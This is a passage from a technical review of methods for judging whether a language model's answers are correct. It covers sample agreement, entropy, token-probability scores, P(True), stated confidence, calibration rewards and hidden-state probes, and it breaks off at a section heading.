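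More recent comparisons still favour methods of this kind. Arana and colleagues took five samples per prompt from GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and a smaller model from each company, and computed the entropy of the extracted answers. This entropy predicted errors with an AUROC of 0.64 to 0.80, depending on the model. They report that semantic entropy did no better, but their version grouped answers by exact match, so it was nearly the same calculation. *The Origins of Stochasticity* (Ou, Liang and colleagues, 2026) compared 21 uncertainty methods, and two of Lin and colleagues' measures of agreement did best overall. One averages the similarity between responses, and the other estimates how many different meanings they contain.

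Farquhar et al. and Arana et al. graded one answer per question, so their tests don't compare different answers to the same question. An AUROC of 0.79 means that semantic entropy is fairly good at finding the questions a model is likely to get wrong, which helps in deciding when to withhold an answer.

### What each measure can rank

Lin and colleagues distinguish uncertainty, which describes a prompt, from confidence, which describes a particular response. Semantic entropy measures uncertainty, so every response to a given prompt gets the same value, and its within-question discrimination, W, is exactly 0.5.

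All responses with the same answer get the same share. The share can rank "ten" above "nine", but it ties two responses that both conclude "ten", even if one has a sound argument and the other a lucky guess. These ties are harmless for someone who wants only the answer, since both responses are correct or both are wrong. But someone who also wants to use the reasoning can't rely on the share to choose between them.

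When the samples for a question contain only two answers, ranking by share gets either every pair right or every pair wrong. Suppose seven responses answer "ten" and three answer "nine". There are 21 pairs with one response from each group, and "ten" has the larger share in all of them, so W is 1 if "ten" is correct and 0 if "nine" is. Over many such questions, weighted equally, W is the proportion on which the majority answer is correct. W for a single question can fall between 0 and 1 if there are several wrong answers. For example, if three responses are correct and the wrong ones form groups of four, two and one, the correct answer has the larger share in 9 of the 21 mixed pairs, and W is 0.43.

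Lin and colleagues score each response by its average similarity to all the samples. This can separate responses that would tie under a strict grouping. In their experiments, scores for individual responses generally predicted correctness better than scores for the whole prompt did. However, a response can also score well because its wording is typical, which has no obvious connection to whether it is true.

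If there are only two samples and they conflict, each answer has one vote, so the shares can't rank them. If the question has a single correct answer, at least one response must be wrong, but the conflict doesn't show which. Lin and colleagues give an example of a question with two correct answers. Someone who asked in 2023 when the Philadelphia Eagles last won the Super Bowl could correctly be told 2017 or 2018, because the game took place in February 2018 but belonged to the 2017 season.

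### Ten samples that split 7 to 3

Suppose that in ten samples on the primes question, the answer is "ten" seven times and "nine" three times. The entropy is −(0.7 ln 0.7 + 0.3 ln 0.3), or 0.61 nats, which is close to the maximum of 0.69 for two answers. It would be the same if "nine" appeared seven times and "ten" three times.

The observed share of 70% is only an estimate of how often the model writes "ten" with these settings. The Wilson interval gives a range of plausible values for that frequency. If s is the observed share and z is 1.96 for a 95% interval, its limits are

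[s + z²/2n ± z√(s(1 − s)/n + z²/4n²)] ÷ (1 + z²/n)

For seven out of ten, the limits are about 0.40 and 0.89. The model may well write "ten" less than half the time.

An exact test leads to the same conclusion. If the model were equally likely to write either answer, all 1,024 possible sequences of ten votes would be equally likely. "Ten" gets at least seven votes in 176 of them, and "nine" does in another 176. A model with no preference would therefore produce a split of 7 to 3 or wider in 352 of 1,024 cases, so such a split is not unusual. The two-sided p-value is 0.34, which is not the probability that "nine" is correct or that the model has no preference.

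If a hundred samples split 70 to 30, the entropy is still 0.61 nats, but the interval for the share of "ten" narrows to about 0.60 to 0.78 and the p-value falls to about 0.00008. The model almost certainly writes "ten" more often than "nine". More samples would measure that preference more precisely, but they wouldn't show whether "ten" is correct.

To estimate the probability that the majority answer is correct, we need to know how often the majority was right when this model's samples split about 7 to 3 on similar questions with known answers. If it was right in 80% of those cases, we have reason to favour "ten". If it was right in 40%, and either "nine" or "ten" must be correct, we have reason to favour "nine".

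### How many samples a ranking needs

The closer two answers are in frequency, the more samples it takes to find which one the model gives more often. If the model gives one answer 70% of the time and another 30%, the more common answer will be ahead after 15 samples about 95% of the time. If the shares are 55% and 45%, reaching 95% takes about 270 samples.

Published advice suggests using far fewer samples. Wang and colleagues found that five or ten samples provided most of the improvement in accuracy from voting. Kuhn and colleagues found that fewer than 20 were often enough for semantic entropy, and Lin and colleagues saw useful results with three. These results are averages over many questions. On a large share of questions, one answer dominates and a few samples are enough to show it, but close splits, where someone most needs help choosing, require far more.

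The choice of statistic also matters when samples are few. *How Uncertain Is the Grade?* (Li, Yang and colleagues, 2026) compares several for models that mark students' work, and warns that entropy can fluctuate considerably in small samples. One alternative is the gap between the shares of samples giving the most common and second most common answers. Suppose ten samples split evenly between two answers on one question, while on a second question five agree and the other five each give a different answer. The largest share is 0.5 in both cases. Entropy is higher for the second question (1.50 against 0.69), which suggests more uncertainty, even though only that question has a clear leading answer. The gap reflects that lead, at 0.4 for the second question and zero for the first.

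### How agreement relates to accuracy

Answers that more samples agree on are correct more often. Wang and colleagues found a high correlation between the majority's share and accuracy on school mathematics problems. When Lin and colleagues kept only the half of one model's trivia answers with the most agreement, accuracy rose from 62% to around 90%. Most of this relationship could come from easy questions, on which samples tend to be unanimous and correct. The success of majority voting is better evidence that agreement helps rank answers to the same question, because voting selects among those answers.

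How often answers with a given level of agreement are correct varies widely between models. In *Small Models Exhibit Limited Answer Consistency in Repetition Trials*, Pinhanez, Cavalin and colleagues (2026) gave models a general knowledge test with four options per question and asked each question ten times. They called an answer consistent if the model gave it at least nine times. The table shows some of their results.

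| Model | Temperature | Questions answered consistently | Accuracy on those questions | All questions answered consistently and wrongly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek 7B | 0.3 | 74% | 55% | 33% |
| DeepSeek 7B | 1.0 | 34% | 71% | 10% |
| Llama 3 8B Instruct | 0.3 | 79% | 73% | 22% |
| Llama 3 8B Instruct | 1.0 | 50% | 86% | 7% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.3 | 98% | 81% | 18% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 1.0 | 94% | 83% | 16% |

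When nine out of ten answers matched, accuracy was 55% in one row and 86% in another, so 90% agreement doesn't mean a 90% chance of being correct.

Lowering the temperature makes a model's answers agree more often without making them much more accurate. Reducing it from 1.0 to 0.3 raised the consistency of the 8-billion-parameter Llama model from 50% to 79%, while its average accuracy rose only from 61.6% to 64.5%. The same change tripled the share of questions to which the model gave a consistent but wrong answer.

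For the 70-billion-parameter model, agreement was almost useless for separating correct answers from incorrect ones because it was nearly always high. The model answered 98% of questions consistently at the lower temperature, and its accuracy on those was 81%, practically the same as its average accuracy over all questions. Ou and colleagues likewise found that larger models had lower uncertainty estimates.

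### Self-consistent errors

A self-consistent error is a wrong answer that the model gives in most or all of its samples. In *Too Consistent to Detect*, Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025) apply the term only when the response at temperature zero is wrong and all 15 further samples at temperature 0.5 have the same meaning. Ranking the samples cannot help in these cases, because none of them is correct.

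Tan and colleagues counted self-consistent errors, in which a model repeats the same wrong answer across samples, in nine Qwen and Llama models with 1 billion to 72 billion parameters. The models answered science and trivia questions. Errors that varied between samples became much rarer as the models grew, but the number of self-consistent errors stayed about the same or rose slightly, so they made up a growing share of the mistakes.

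Pinhanez and colleagues' results fit this pattern, although their threshold is nine out of ten and agreement is easier with only four options to choose from. At a temperature of 0.3, consistent errors made up about 60% of the questions the 8-billion-parameter Llama model got wrong and about 95% of those the 70-billion-parameter model got wrong. As a share of all questions, consistent errors were slightly less common in the larger model at 0.3 but more than twice as common at 1.0. Whether they "grow with model size" therefore depends on the temperature and on whether they are measured as a share of all questions or only of those the model got wrong.

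Reasoning before answering may also make errors more uniform. In *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices*, Althoubi (2026) compared models with the same weights with reasoning mode on and off, over 74,944 samples. In all ten comparisons, two independently drawn wrong answers were more likely to match when reasoning was on. This weakens the assumption behind majority voting that wrong answers tend to differ from one another.

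A short calculation shows how much coincidence matters. Let p be the chance that a response is correct and q the chance that two wrong responses give the same answer. If two responses agree, the chance that they are correct is

p² ÷ [p² + (1 − p)²q]

If a model has a 60% chance of answering a question correctly, two independent samples that agree are 92% likely to be correct when two wrong answers have a 20% chance of matching, but only 79% likely when that chance is 60%. Reasoning can make wrong answers match more often, but it often raises accuracy too, so agreement between reasoning models is not necessarily weaker evidence overall. But nobody can calculate the strength of that evidence from accuracy alone.

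Tan and colleagues also tested which methods detect self-consistent errors. They compared correct answers with each kind of error separately, using four models and two question sets. The methods included the average probability of the tokens, the model's own judgement of whether its answer was true, and a probe, a small classifier trained to predict correctness from hidden states. The table gives the range of AUROC values.

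| Method | Errors that vary between samples | Self-consistent errors |
|---|---|---|
| Semantic entropy | 0.82–0.92 | 0.36–0.54 |
| Average token probability | 0.65–0.86 | 0.46–0.63 |
| Model's own judgement | 0.67–0.85 | 0.53–0.75 |
| Probe on the same model | 0.86–0.96 | 0.75–0.86 |
| Probes on two models | 0.89–0.98 | 0.81–0.93 |

Semantic entropy failed largely because the researchers selected the self-consistent errors for unanimous agreement but did not select the correct answers that way. Entropy therefore had almost no chance of marking the errors as more uncertain. The drop for the other methods is more informative because the selection did not guarantee it.

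Adding a second model helped because different models often repeat different errors. Llama-3.1-70B consistently made the same errors on only 9.6% of the questions on which Qwen2.5-14B made self-consistent errors. However, the probes need labelled training examples, and the experiment again graded only one answer per question.

Common misconceptions are one likely source of self-consistent errors. *The Confidence Manifold* (2026) applied semantic entropy to TruthfulQA, a benchmark of questions that people often get wrong, and the AUROC was only 0.58. Wrong answers had slightly higher entropy on average, but the difference was too small to identify them reliably. Farquhar and colleagues designed semantic entropy to detect arbitrary errors that change with the random seed, and explicitly excluded cases where a model has learned something false. Because entropy can miss such cases, *Entropy Alone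 is Insufficient for Safe Selective Prediction in LLMs* (2026) recommends combining it with a trained probe, although its tests cover only short answers from models with 3 billion to 8 billion parameters.

### Variation at temperature zero

Rounding can make a model's responses differ even at temperature zero, because the result of a long sum can depend on the order of addition.

If a computer keeps only three significant digits, adding 0.4 to 100 gives 100.4, which rounds to 100. Adding another 0.4 gives 100 again. If it adds the two small numbers first, it gets 0.8, and the total of 100.8 rounds to 101. Real hardware keeps more digits, but the order of addition can still change the last few digits of a model's token scores, which come from sums with thousands of terms.

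The order of addition changes because a server processes requests from many users together in a batch, and the number of requests in the batch can affect how the chip divides each sum into parts. The user can't see or control this. The tiny change in the scores matters only when two tokens are almost tied.

Different responses at temperature zero therefore mean that two tokens were almost equally likely at some point in the text, but these may have been two ways of starting a sentence rather than "ten" and "nine".

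Identical responses from repeated runs at temperature zero are even weaker evidence, because they are essentially one calculation repeated. A hundred of them count as one sample. Lin and colleagues note that sampling-based measures fail here because the entropy is zero and the share of responses that agree is 100% whether the answer is right or wrong. Informative variation has to come from another source, such as a higher temperature or a reworded prompt.

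## Ranking responses by the model's own confidence

Counting how many samples reach each answer can't rank two responses that agree, or two that disagree when there are no other samples. A score based on the model's own probabilities, or on its rating of its own work, can rank the responses in both cases. In the experiments that test this directly, such scores rank a correct answer above an incorrect answer to the same question somewhat more than half the time on average, and rarely more than 70% of the time.

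### How to compute the scores

The most direct score is the probability of the response itself. It is a product with one factor for each token, so it shrinks as the text gets longer, and a bare wrong answer would usually outscore a correct one with its working written out. Taking the nth root, where n is the number of tokens, removes this penalty:

length-normalised response probability = (p₁ × p₂ × … × pₙ)^(1/n)

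Here p₁ is the probability the model gave to the first token it wrote, p₂ the probability of the second, and so on. The result is a kind of average probability per token.

Self-certainty and the logit gap ignore which token the sampling procedure picked. They measure how strongly the model favoured its leading candidates at each step. If q₁, q₂ and so on are the probabilities of the K most likely candidates, in descending order, then

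self-certainty = −(ln q₁ + ln q₂ + … + ln q_K) ÷ K

logit gap = ln q₁ − ln q_K

Zhou and colleagues set K to 20 and average each measure over all the tokens in a response. A logit is a token's raw score before the model converts it to a probability, and the logit gap is the difference between two such scores. If three candidate tokens have raw scores of 2, 1 and 0, self-certainty is 1.41 and the logit gap is 2. Doubling the scores to 4, 2 and 0 raises the top candidate's probability from 67% to 87%, self-certainty to 2.14 and the logit gap to 4.

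Suppose two responses to the primes question are identical up to a token where the model gives "ten" a probability of 70% and "nine" 30%, and one response says "ten" while the other says "nine". At that token, the response that says "ten" scores higher on response probability, but both score the same on self-certainty and the logit gap. Their scores on those two measures can differ only at later tokens.

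The remaining scores come from asking the model about its response. For verbal confidence, a researcher adds a request to the end of the response, and the model writes a rating, such as a number from 0 to 100. For P(True), the model has to answer true or false (or 1 or 0), and the researcher records the probability of the token for "true" instead of the token the model writes. If that probability is 0.97 for one response and 0.81 for another, the model will most likely write "true" both times, but P(True) still ranks the first response higher.

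| Score | Access needed | Extra work |
|---|---|---|
| Response probability | Probability of each token written | None |
| Self-certainty, logit gap | Highest token probabilities at each step | None |
| Verbal confidence | Text only | A short follow-up request |
| P(True) | Probability of one token | A short follow-up request |

The follow-up takes little compute. In the experiments of Taubenfeld and colleagues, it added about 20 tokens to responses that typically ran to hundreds, and the model had to generate only one more token. Getting token probabilities is a bigger obstacle, because some hosted models don't return them. *Calibrating Verbalized Confidence with Self-Generated Distractors* (2025) works around this by replacing P(True) with a confidence number that the model states.

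### What else moves the scores

Token probabilities measure how predictable a text was to the model, and text can be predictable for reasons unrelated to whether it is correct. A response of four tokens with probabilities of 0.9, 0.8, 0.5 and 0.9 has a length-normalised probability of 0.75. If the model adds six tokens of stock phrasing at 0.99 each, the score rises to 0.89, although the answer is the same. Normalising for length removes the penalty on long responses, but it also allows fluent, conventional padding to raise the score.

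The logit gap also depends on the kind of token. Zhou and colleagues sorted the tokens of 660,480 responses by the characters they contain. The average gap was 14.6 for tokens made of ordinary words, 18.5 for punctuation and formatting, 19.6 for mathematical symbols and 23.1 for digits. A response that shows more arithmetic can therefore score higher than one that explains the same steps in words. When the model splits a word into two tokens, the average gap rises from 15.1 at the first to 21.4 at the second, probably because the first token leaves few ways to finish the word.

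Correcting for these effects helped only a little. Giving the four kinds of token equal weight raised W, the within-question discrimination, by about 0.01 to 0.02 in four of the five models and lowered it slightly in the fifth. Leaving out digits and a small group of unclassified tokens raised the average by 0.008, and leaving out the later pieces of words raised it by 0.003. Token type distorts the scores, but it doesn't seem to be the main reason they rank answers poorly.

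Verbal ratings have a different weakness because models use very little of the scale. *Screen Before You Interpret* (2026) tested 33 models on general knowledge questions, and the median model gave a rating of 90 or more on 91% of them. In *Verbal Confidence Saturation in 3-9B Open-Weight Instruction-Tuned LLMs* (2026), only 3% to 13% of the small models' ratings were below the top rating. Two responses to the same question will often tie at 95 or 100, so their ratings can't be used to rank them.

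### Four scores on the same responses

Taubenfeld and colleagues compared two kinds of verbal rating with response probability and P(True). They used nine open models from the Gemma 2, Qwen2.5 and Mistral families, with 2 billion to 123 billion parameters. The models answered questions from four datasets, two of math problems and two covering a wider range of reasoning and knowledge. The researchers sampled 30 responses to each question.

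| Score | W | Calibration error | Brier score | Samples saved by weighting votes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Verbal rating, 0 or 1 | 52.2% | 0.005 | 0.187 | 10% |
| Verbal rating, 0 to 100 | 56.1% | 0.046 | 0.173 | 30% |
| Response probability | 59.0% | 0.090 | 0.192 | 31% |
| P(True) | 62.3% | 0.030 | 0.182 | 46% |

The calibration errors and Brier scores are those the researchers obtained after rescaling each score to fit the data.

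The most instructive comparison is between the binary rating and P(True), in the first and last rows. They come from almost the same request and differ mainly in that the binary rating uses the model's written verdict, while P(True) uses the probability behind it. That change accounts for a difference of ten percentage points, which suggests that these models' probabilities contained information about their answers that a written 0 or 1 leaves out.

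Even the best of these values is modest, because a W of about 62% raises accuracy by at most six percentage points when someone chooses between two responses.

A wide gap between two responses' scores is better evidence of which is more reliable than a narrow one. When researchers tested P(True) with the 9-billion-parameter Gemma model on one of the mathematics datasets, W rose almost steadily as the gap widened. But this result covers only one model and one dataset, and the researchers measured the gap in percentiles, so it doesn't provide a threshold that applies to other models.

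To learn what affected the confidence scores, Taubenfeld and colleagues asked two doctoral students to read 90 responses, without knowing the scores or the correct answers, and look for patterns that made them doubt a response. The students found such patterns in 67% of the responses with relatively low confidence and 33% of those with relatively high confidence. Low scores were associated with skipped calculations and with final answers that weren't among the options. They were not strongly associated with visible wavering between options, which a human reader might well take as a sign of doubt. The sample included equal numbers of correct and incorrect low-scoring responses, so the scores did not just reflect correctness. All 90 responses came from cases where weighted and unweighted votes disagreed, so the pattern may be weaker elsewhere.

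Whether P(True) or a verbal rating works better can depend on the model. *Calibrated Confidence Estimation for Tabular Question Answering* (2026) tested five models on questions about tables. For four of them, verbal ratings were little better than chance, and P(True) did better. For the fifth, Gemini 2.5 Flash, the verbal rating had an AUROC of 0.812 and P(True) had 0.507. These values were calculated over all the questions pooled together, so they don't measure W, but they are a good reason to test both scores on the model in use.

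### Weighting votes by confidence

With more than two responses, confidence can be combined with vote counting. Taubenfeld and colleagues' method, confidence-informed self-consistency, weights each response's vote by exp(score / T), where score is the response's confidence score and T is a temperature applied to these scores instead of to tokens. A very high T gives every response nearly the same weight, as in an ordinary majority vote, and a very low T gives nearly all the weight to the response with the highest score.

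Suppose three responses answer "nine", each with a P(True) of 0.90, and two answer "ten", each with a P(True) of 0.95. When T is 1, each "ten" counts 1.05 times as much as each "nine", so "nine" wins by 3 to 2.1. Lowering T to 0.1 raises that ratio to 1.65, and "ten" wins by 3.3 to 3.

The choice of T matters because P(True) values tend to be close together. Without this rescaling, weighting by P(True) saved 32% of samples instead of 46%. In their original work on self-consistency, Wang and colleagues weighted votes by response probability with little success. Taubenfeld and colleagues report that those scores were too similar to make a difference. They chose T separately for each model and score using graded answers to a tenth of the questions, so choosing T this way requires graded examples.

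On average, an ordinary vote needed 18.6 responses to match the accuracy of a P(True)-weighted vote among ten, and 8.4 to match one among five. These averages are slightly low, because the researchers recorded 31 responses whenever an ordinary vote among 30 was still less accurate.

Accuracy improved much less than these savings suggest. When both methods used ten responses, the weighted vote was 1.1% more accurate in relative terms, which would take a model from 70% to about 70.8%. An ordinary vote gains little accuracy from its later responses, so it needs many more of them to match even a slight improvement.

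Zhou and colleagues got a similar gain with more recent models and a simpler rule. They ranked all the responses to a question by their average logit gap over the last 500 tokens, then gave the lowest-ranked response one vote, the second-lowest two votes, and so on. With 256 responses per question, accuracy rose from 78.7% under a majority vote to 79.7%. Accuracy rose for four of the five models and fell very slightly for the other, OpenAI's open model GPT-OSS-20B.

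### Token certainty finds easier questions

Zhou and colleagues' main experiment tested how well token certainty ranks answers and how well it ranks questions. They used five open models released in 2025 and 2026, two sets of competition mathematics problems (AIME 2024 and 2025) and a set of graduate-level science questions (GPQA-Diamond). They computed four measures on the same responses: self-certainty, the logit gap, negative entropy (which is higher when probability is concentrated on few tokens) and the log of the highest token probability.

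They used W weighted by question for ranking answers and the C-Index for ranking questions. The C-Index is the chance that, of two questions with different success rates, the one the model answers correctly more often also has the higher average certainty. The table gives the results for the logit gap.

| Model | Ranking answers to one question (W) | Ranking all questions (C-Index) | Ranking only questions with mixed results (C-Index) |
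|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 0.674 | 0.764 | 0.730 |
| Qwen3-32B | 0.647 | 0.758 | 0.734 |
| Gemma 4 E4B | 0.656 | 0.776 | 0.745 |
| Gemma 4 26B | 0.568 | 0.732 | 0.498 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 0.529 | 0.668 | 0.621 |
| Average | 0.615 | 0.740 | 0.666 |

For every model and measure, certainty was better at ranking questions than at choosing between answers. For GPT-OSS-20B, it was almost useless for choosing between answers, with W between 0.51 and 0.53 on all four measures.

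Comparing the first two columns exaggerates the difference. W covers only questions with mixed results, while the first C-Index also includes very easy and very hard questions, which are the easiest to tell apart. When Zhou and colleagues ranked only the questions with mixed results, the average C-Index fell from 0.740 to 0.666. The remaining advantage over W is 0.051, with a 95% interval from −0.007 to 0.112, so it might be zero. For Gemma 4 26B, W was higher, but that difference was also too uncertain to rely on. The advantages for negative entropy and the highest token probability also shrank, but their intervals stayed above zero.

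The C-Index compares averages over many responses to each question, while W compares responses one at a time. Averaging removes much of the random variation between responses, which also makes the C-Index comparison easier. Some of the difference between the columns may come from the averaging rather than from what certainty measures.

None of this makes the signal for ranking answers any stronger, and a W of 0.615 is still modest.

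The choice of measure matters only for some models. Averaged over all five models, W was 0.615 for both self-certainty and the logit gap, 0.532 for negative entropy, and 0.528 for the highest token probability. For Qwen3-8B, W was 0.674 with the logit gap and about 0.5 with either negative entropy or the highest token probability. For Gemma 4 E4B, negative entropy and the highest token probability did slightly better than the other two measures.

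The log of the highest token probability is closely related to response probability, since the two differ only where sampling picks another token. Yet response probability had a W of 59% in Taubenfeld and colleagues' experiments. One possible reason for the difference is that their responses were typically hundreds of tokens long, while those in Zhou and colleagues' study could be tens of thousands. An average over that many tokens gives very little weight to the few that decide the answer.

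### Where in the response the signal lies

If length dilutes the signal, scoring only part of a response should help, and Zhou and colleagues found that it does when the part is near the end. For the logit gap, the last 1,000 tokens had a W of 0.626, slightly above the 0.615 for the whole response. The first 1,000 tokens had an average W of 0.500, so they contained no usable information about which answer was right. They were almost as good as the whole response for ranking questions, though, with a C-Index of 0.723 against 0.740.

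Scoring only the last 5% of each response gave the highest average W, 0.651. This was the best of ten window lengths tried on the same data, so the figure is probably a little too high. Scoring only the last 1,000 tokens raised W in 9 of the 15 combinations of model and dataset, but lowered the average for Gemma 4 26B from 0.568 to 0.533.

The text around the final answer evidently contains much of the same information as the answer itself. The tokens that state the answer had a W of 0.633, but removing them from the last 1,000 tokens left W almost unchanged, at 0.628. When the researchers divided the closing summary into quarters, W rose from 0.537 in the first to 0.621 in the last.

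*Inference Time Optimization with Confidence Dynamics* (2026) offers an explanation based on how models learn to reason. Training that rewards correct answers reinforces responses that all reach the same answer, while the incorrect responses to a question reach different answers. Confidence should therefore rise more over the course of a correct response than an incorrect one. This argument depends on assumptions about the training responses, and self-consistent errors are an obvious difficulty because those wrong responses also reach the same answer.

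Using the difference between early and late tokens can save a lot of computation. Zhou and colleagues used the model's certainty over the first 1,000 tokens of each response to decide how many samples a question needed. They stopped once 32 responses had started with high certainty, or after 256 responses. They then weighted each response's vote by its certainty over the last 500 tokens. This method reached 79.5% accuracy with 17.6% of the tokens needed for 256 samples per question. Nearly all of the saving came from recognising easy questions, and the small gain in accuracy over a majority vote came from ranking the answers.

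### Rewording the prompt or changing the answer

A useful confidence score should stay the same when someone rewords the prompt without changing its meaning, and should be able to change when the answer changes. In *Calibration Is Not Enough*, Xia, Ulmer and colleagues (2026) tested ten confidence methods for both properties, using 11 models and four sets of factual questions.

To measure robustness to rewording, the researchers asked each question with ten versions of the instructions, such as "answer the question" and "provide an answer to the question", and kept the responses that had the same meaning. Robustness is 1 minus the average standard deviation of the confidence scores across versions. To measure sensitivity to changes of answer, they drew ten responses at a temperature of 0.7 and grouped them by meaning. Sensitivity compares the typical difference in score between the largest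 and smallest groups with the typical difference inside the largest group. A sensitivity of zero means that changing the answer moves the score no more than changing the wording.

The table shows their results for PopQA, a set of questions about lesser-known people and things, averaged over the models.

| Score | AUROC, all questions | Robustness | Sensitivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Response likelihood | 0.84 | 0.95 | 0.20 |
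| Response likelihood, rescaled | 0.84 | 0.99 | 0.04 |
| P(True) | 0.80 | 0.93 | 0.25 |
| Verbal confidence | 0.66 | 0.98 | 0.07 |

Most confidence scores barely changed when the prompt changed, but many also barely changed when the answer did. Verbal confidence is the clearest example. A rating that stays near 95 whatever the model answers is robust to changes in the prompt, but it can't be used to rank one answer above another.

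P(True) moved the most in both tests. A robustness of 0.93 means that rewording typically shifted it by about 0.07. That shift is small when deciding whether to trust a single answer, but it can easily reverse the order of two responses with similar scores. Anyone comparing two responses should score both with exactly the same prompt.

Sensitivity doesn't measure whether the score moves in the right direction. In a simulation by Xia and colleagues, a score that was randomly 0 or 1, with the odds set by the question's difficulty, had a sensitivity of 0.18, close to the result for response likelihood. Such a score has a W of only 0.5.

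Low sensitivity doesn't prove that a score ranks badly either. Rescaling the likelihood in the table cuts its sensitivity to a fifth but leaves its AUROC unchanged, because rescaling compresses the numbers without changing their order. A sensitivity of exactly zero is a warning that a score may depend only on the question. In the same simulation, such a score had an AUROC of 0.83 over all questions.

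The rewordings in this study were mild, and bigger changes to the confidence prompt can matter much more. As *Measurement Validity and Representation Dynamics of Confidence Signals in Large Language Models* (2026) points out, most benchmarks use a single template and so can't detect the problem. In the study of small models that gave mostly top ratings, the researchers also tried asking for one of ten confidence categories instead of a number. Most of the models then stopped answering the questions properly, and their accuracy fell from at least 59% to below 5%.

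Larger models can also give inconsistent results, depending on how their confidence is measured. In a test described in *The Metacognitive Profile Atlas* (2026), models had to keep or withdraw each answer after giving it, and DeepSeek-R1 withdrew 95% of its correct answers. *Screen Before You Interpret* reports an AUROC of 0.769 for the same model's numerical ratings on general knowledge questions. By contrast, three Gemma models made usable decisions to keep or withdraw answers, but their numerical ratings were close to chance.

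### Stated confidence in recent frontier models

Companies that sell access to frontier models often withhold token probabilities, so the confidence rating a model writes may be the only score available. A limited search in October 2026 found no study that reports how well a current frontier model's stated confidence separates correct from incorrect answers to the same question. The available results compare answers to different questions.

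The closest study is *A Semantic-Sampling Framework for Evaluating Calibration in Open-Ended Question Answering* (2026), which drew 50 responses to each question from five commercial models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, with a confidence rating for each response. The study averaged the ratings for each question, which removes the differences that could rank the responses. The same data would be enough to calculate W.

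Other studies show that the ratings can be informative. In *ConfidenceBench* (2026), Claude Opus 4.6 answered 76% of questions correctly and had a Brier score of 0.103. Stating 76% confidence in every answer would have given 0.18, so its ratings varied with correctness. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite had an accuracy of 55% and scored 0.367, worse than the 0.25 it would have got by stating 55% every time. But a model could score well on this test just by recognising which questions are hard.

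Some recent models hardly vary their confidence ratings. *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong* (2026) asked models to rate their confidence from 0 to 100 after each answer in a test of question answering with tools. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol gave nearly every answer at least 90. In the two conditions of the test, those answers had an average rating of about 98, and 81% to 83% of them were correct. Claude Fable 5 used more of the scale.

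Evidence that a model's confidence ratings track correctness on one task is weak evidence that they do so on another. *Which Answer Did the Seventeen-Year-Old Write?* (2026) gave models the unusual task of working out which text a teenager had written, and found that a confidence rating was a better guide to which model had produced it than to whether the answer was correct. Confidence had a weak positive correlation with correctness for Claude Fable 5 (0.12), while Gemini 3.1 Pro and Grok 4.5 were more confident when they were wrong. Yet Gemini 3.1 Pro's ratings had an AUROC of 0.765 on the general knowledge questions in *Screen Before You Interpret*.

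These results also make it risky to compare ratings from two different models. If one model usually gives a rating of 98 and the other usually gives 70, the difference between their ratings mostly reflects those tendencies.

### Training models to state their confidence

Developers can also train a model to give better ratings. Models commonly learn to reason through reinforcement learning, which strengthens whatever behaviour earns a reward. A standard reward is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for an incorrect one, so a lucky guess earns as much as a sound argument and stated confidence makes no difference. *Beyond Binary Rewards* (2025) proposed reinforcement learning with calibration rewards (RLCR), in which the model writes a confidence rating with its answer and the reward depends on both. *Mitigating LLM Hallucination via Behaviorally Calibrated Reinforcement Learning* (2025) derives a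 reward of this kind from the Brier score:

reward = outcome − (confidence − outcome)²

The outcome is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for an incorrect one. Suppose an answer has a 60% chance of being correct. If the model states a confidence of 1, the expected reward is 0.6 − 0.4 = 0.2. If it states 0.6, the expected reward is 0.6 − 0.24 = 0.36, which is the maximum. Stating the true chance p gives an expected reward of p². Since p² rises with p, the model also gets a higher expected reward by choosing the answer most likely to be correct. *Reaching Beyond the Mode* (2026) notes a proof of both incentives for a particular class of scoring rules.

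A model trained this way could still be useless for ranking two answers to the same question. If it learns to state its success rate on each question, its ratings will be perfectly calibrated and W will be 0.5. The reward does favour distinguishing correct responses from incorrect ones. On a question the model gets right 60% of the time, rating every response 0.6 gives an average penalty of 0.24, while rating correct responses 1 and incorrect ones 0 gives no penalty. But recognising hard questions may be an easier way to raise the reward, and a low Brier score doesn't show which of the two skills the model has learned.

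*ConfTuner* (2025) uses a related method, fine-tuning a model with a version of the Brier score applied to the confidence-rating tokens. It proves that the ideal rating is the one closest to the chance of being correct given the input. If the input contains only the question, this rating is the same for every response to that question.

*Ranking-Aware Calibration for Reliable Multimodal Reinforcement Learning* (2026) targets the ranking directly, in models that handle images as well as text. During training, the model produces several responses to the same prompt and is penalized unless its confidence in the better response exceeds its confidence in the worse one by a set margin. A score that depends only on the question always incurs this penalty, so the method trains the ability that W measures.

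An approach that uses less compute is to train a model to predict how well its own samples would agree. *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* (2026) did this with a 4-billion-parameter Gemma model, using agreement among ten samples as the target. After training, a single rating had an AUROC of 0.774, compared with 0.701 for a score based on token entropy. A control model trained on shuffled targets had an AUROC of 0.501, so the improvement depended on the real agreement data. However, training also lowered the model's accuracy, and the study can't rule out that the new answers were simply easier to rate. A rating that predicts agreement will also be high when the model repeatedly gives the same wrong answer.

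Other methods change what the model rates. *LoVeC* (2025) trains a model to rate each statement in a long response from 0 to 10, which suits responses that are partly right. *RL-ARC* (2026) uses the confidence a model states during its reasoning as well as its confidence in the answer.

Most comparisons of trained methods don't test whether the methods can rank different answers to the same question. *Shared Experience, Separate Learning* (2026), for example, compares RLCR with several alternatives by computing AUROC over each dataset, which pools answers to different questions. It also leaves out responses without a valid rating, so a method could look better by failing to rate difficult cases.

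*Confidence Comes from Experience* comes closer to the right test because it also compares attempts at questions of similar difficulty. Its method estimates confidence by looking up the outcomes of similar past attempts. Over all attempts, the method's AUROC was 0.08 higher than that of the model's stated confidence. Among attempts at questions of similar difficulty, it was 0.05 higher, so more than half of the improvement remained.

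## Looking for a reliability signal in the model's hidden states

A model computes hidden states before it produces token probabilities or a written rating, and those states could contain evidence about an answer that is missing from the confidence scores. Researchers look for this evidence with probes, which are small classifiers trained on hidden states. Probes often detect errors better than the model's own confidence does. It is much less clear that they add anything to a careful reading of the text, and few experiments have tested them on competing answers to the same question.

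Outsiders can also only probe models with published weights, because a probe needs access to the hidden states. Most of the experiments below used models with fewer than 10 billion parameters, so they are weak evidence about today's largest models.

### How a probe scores a response

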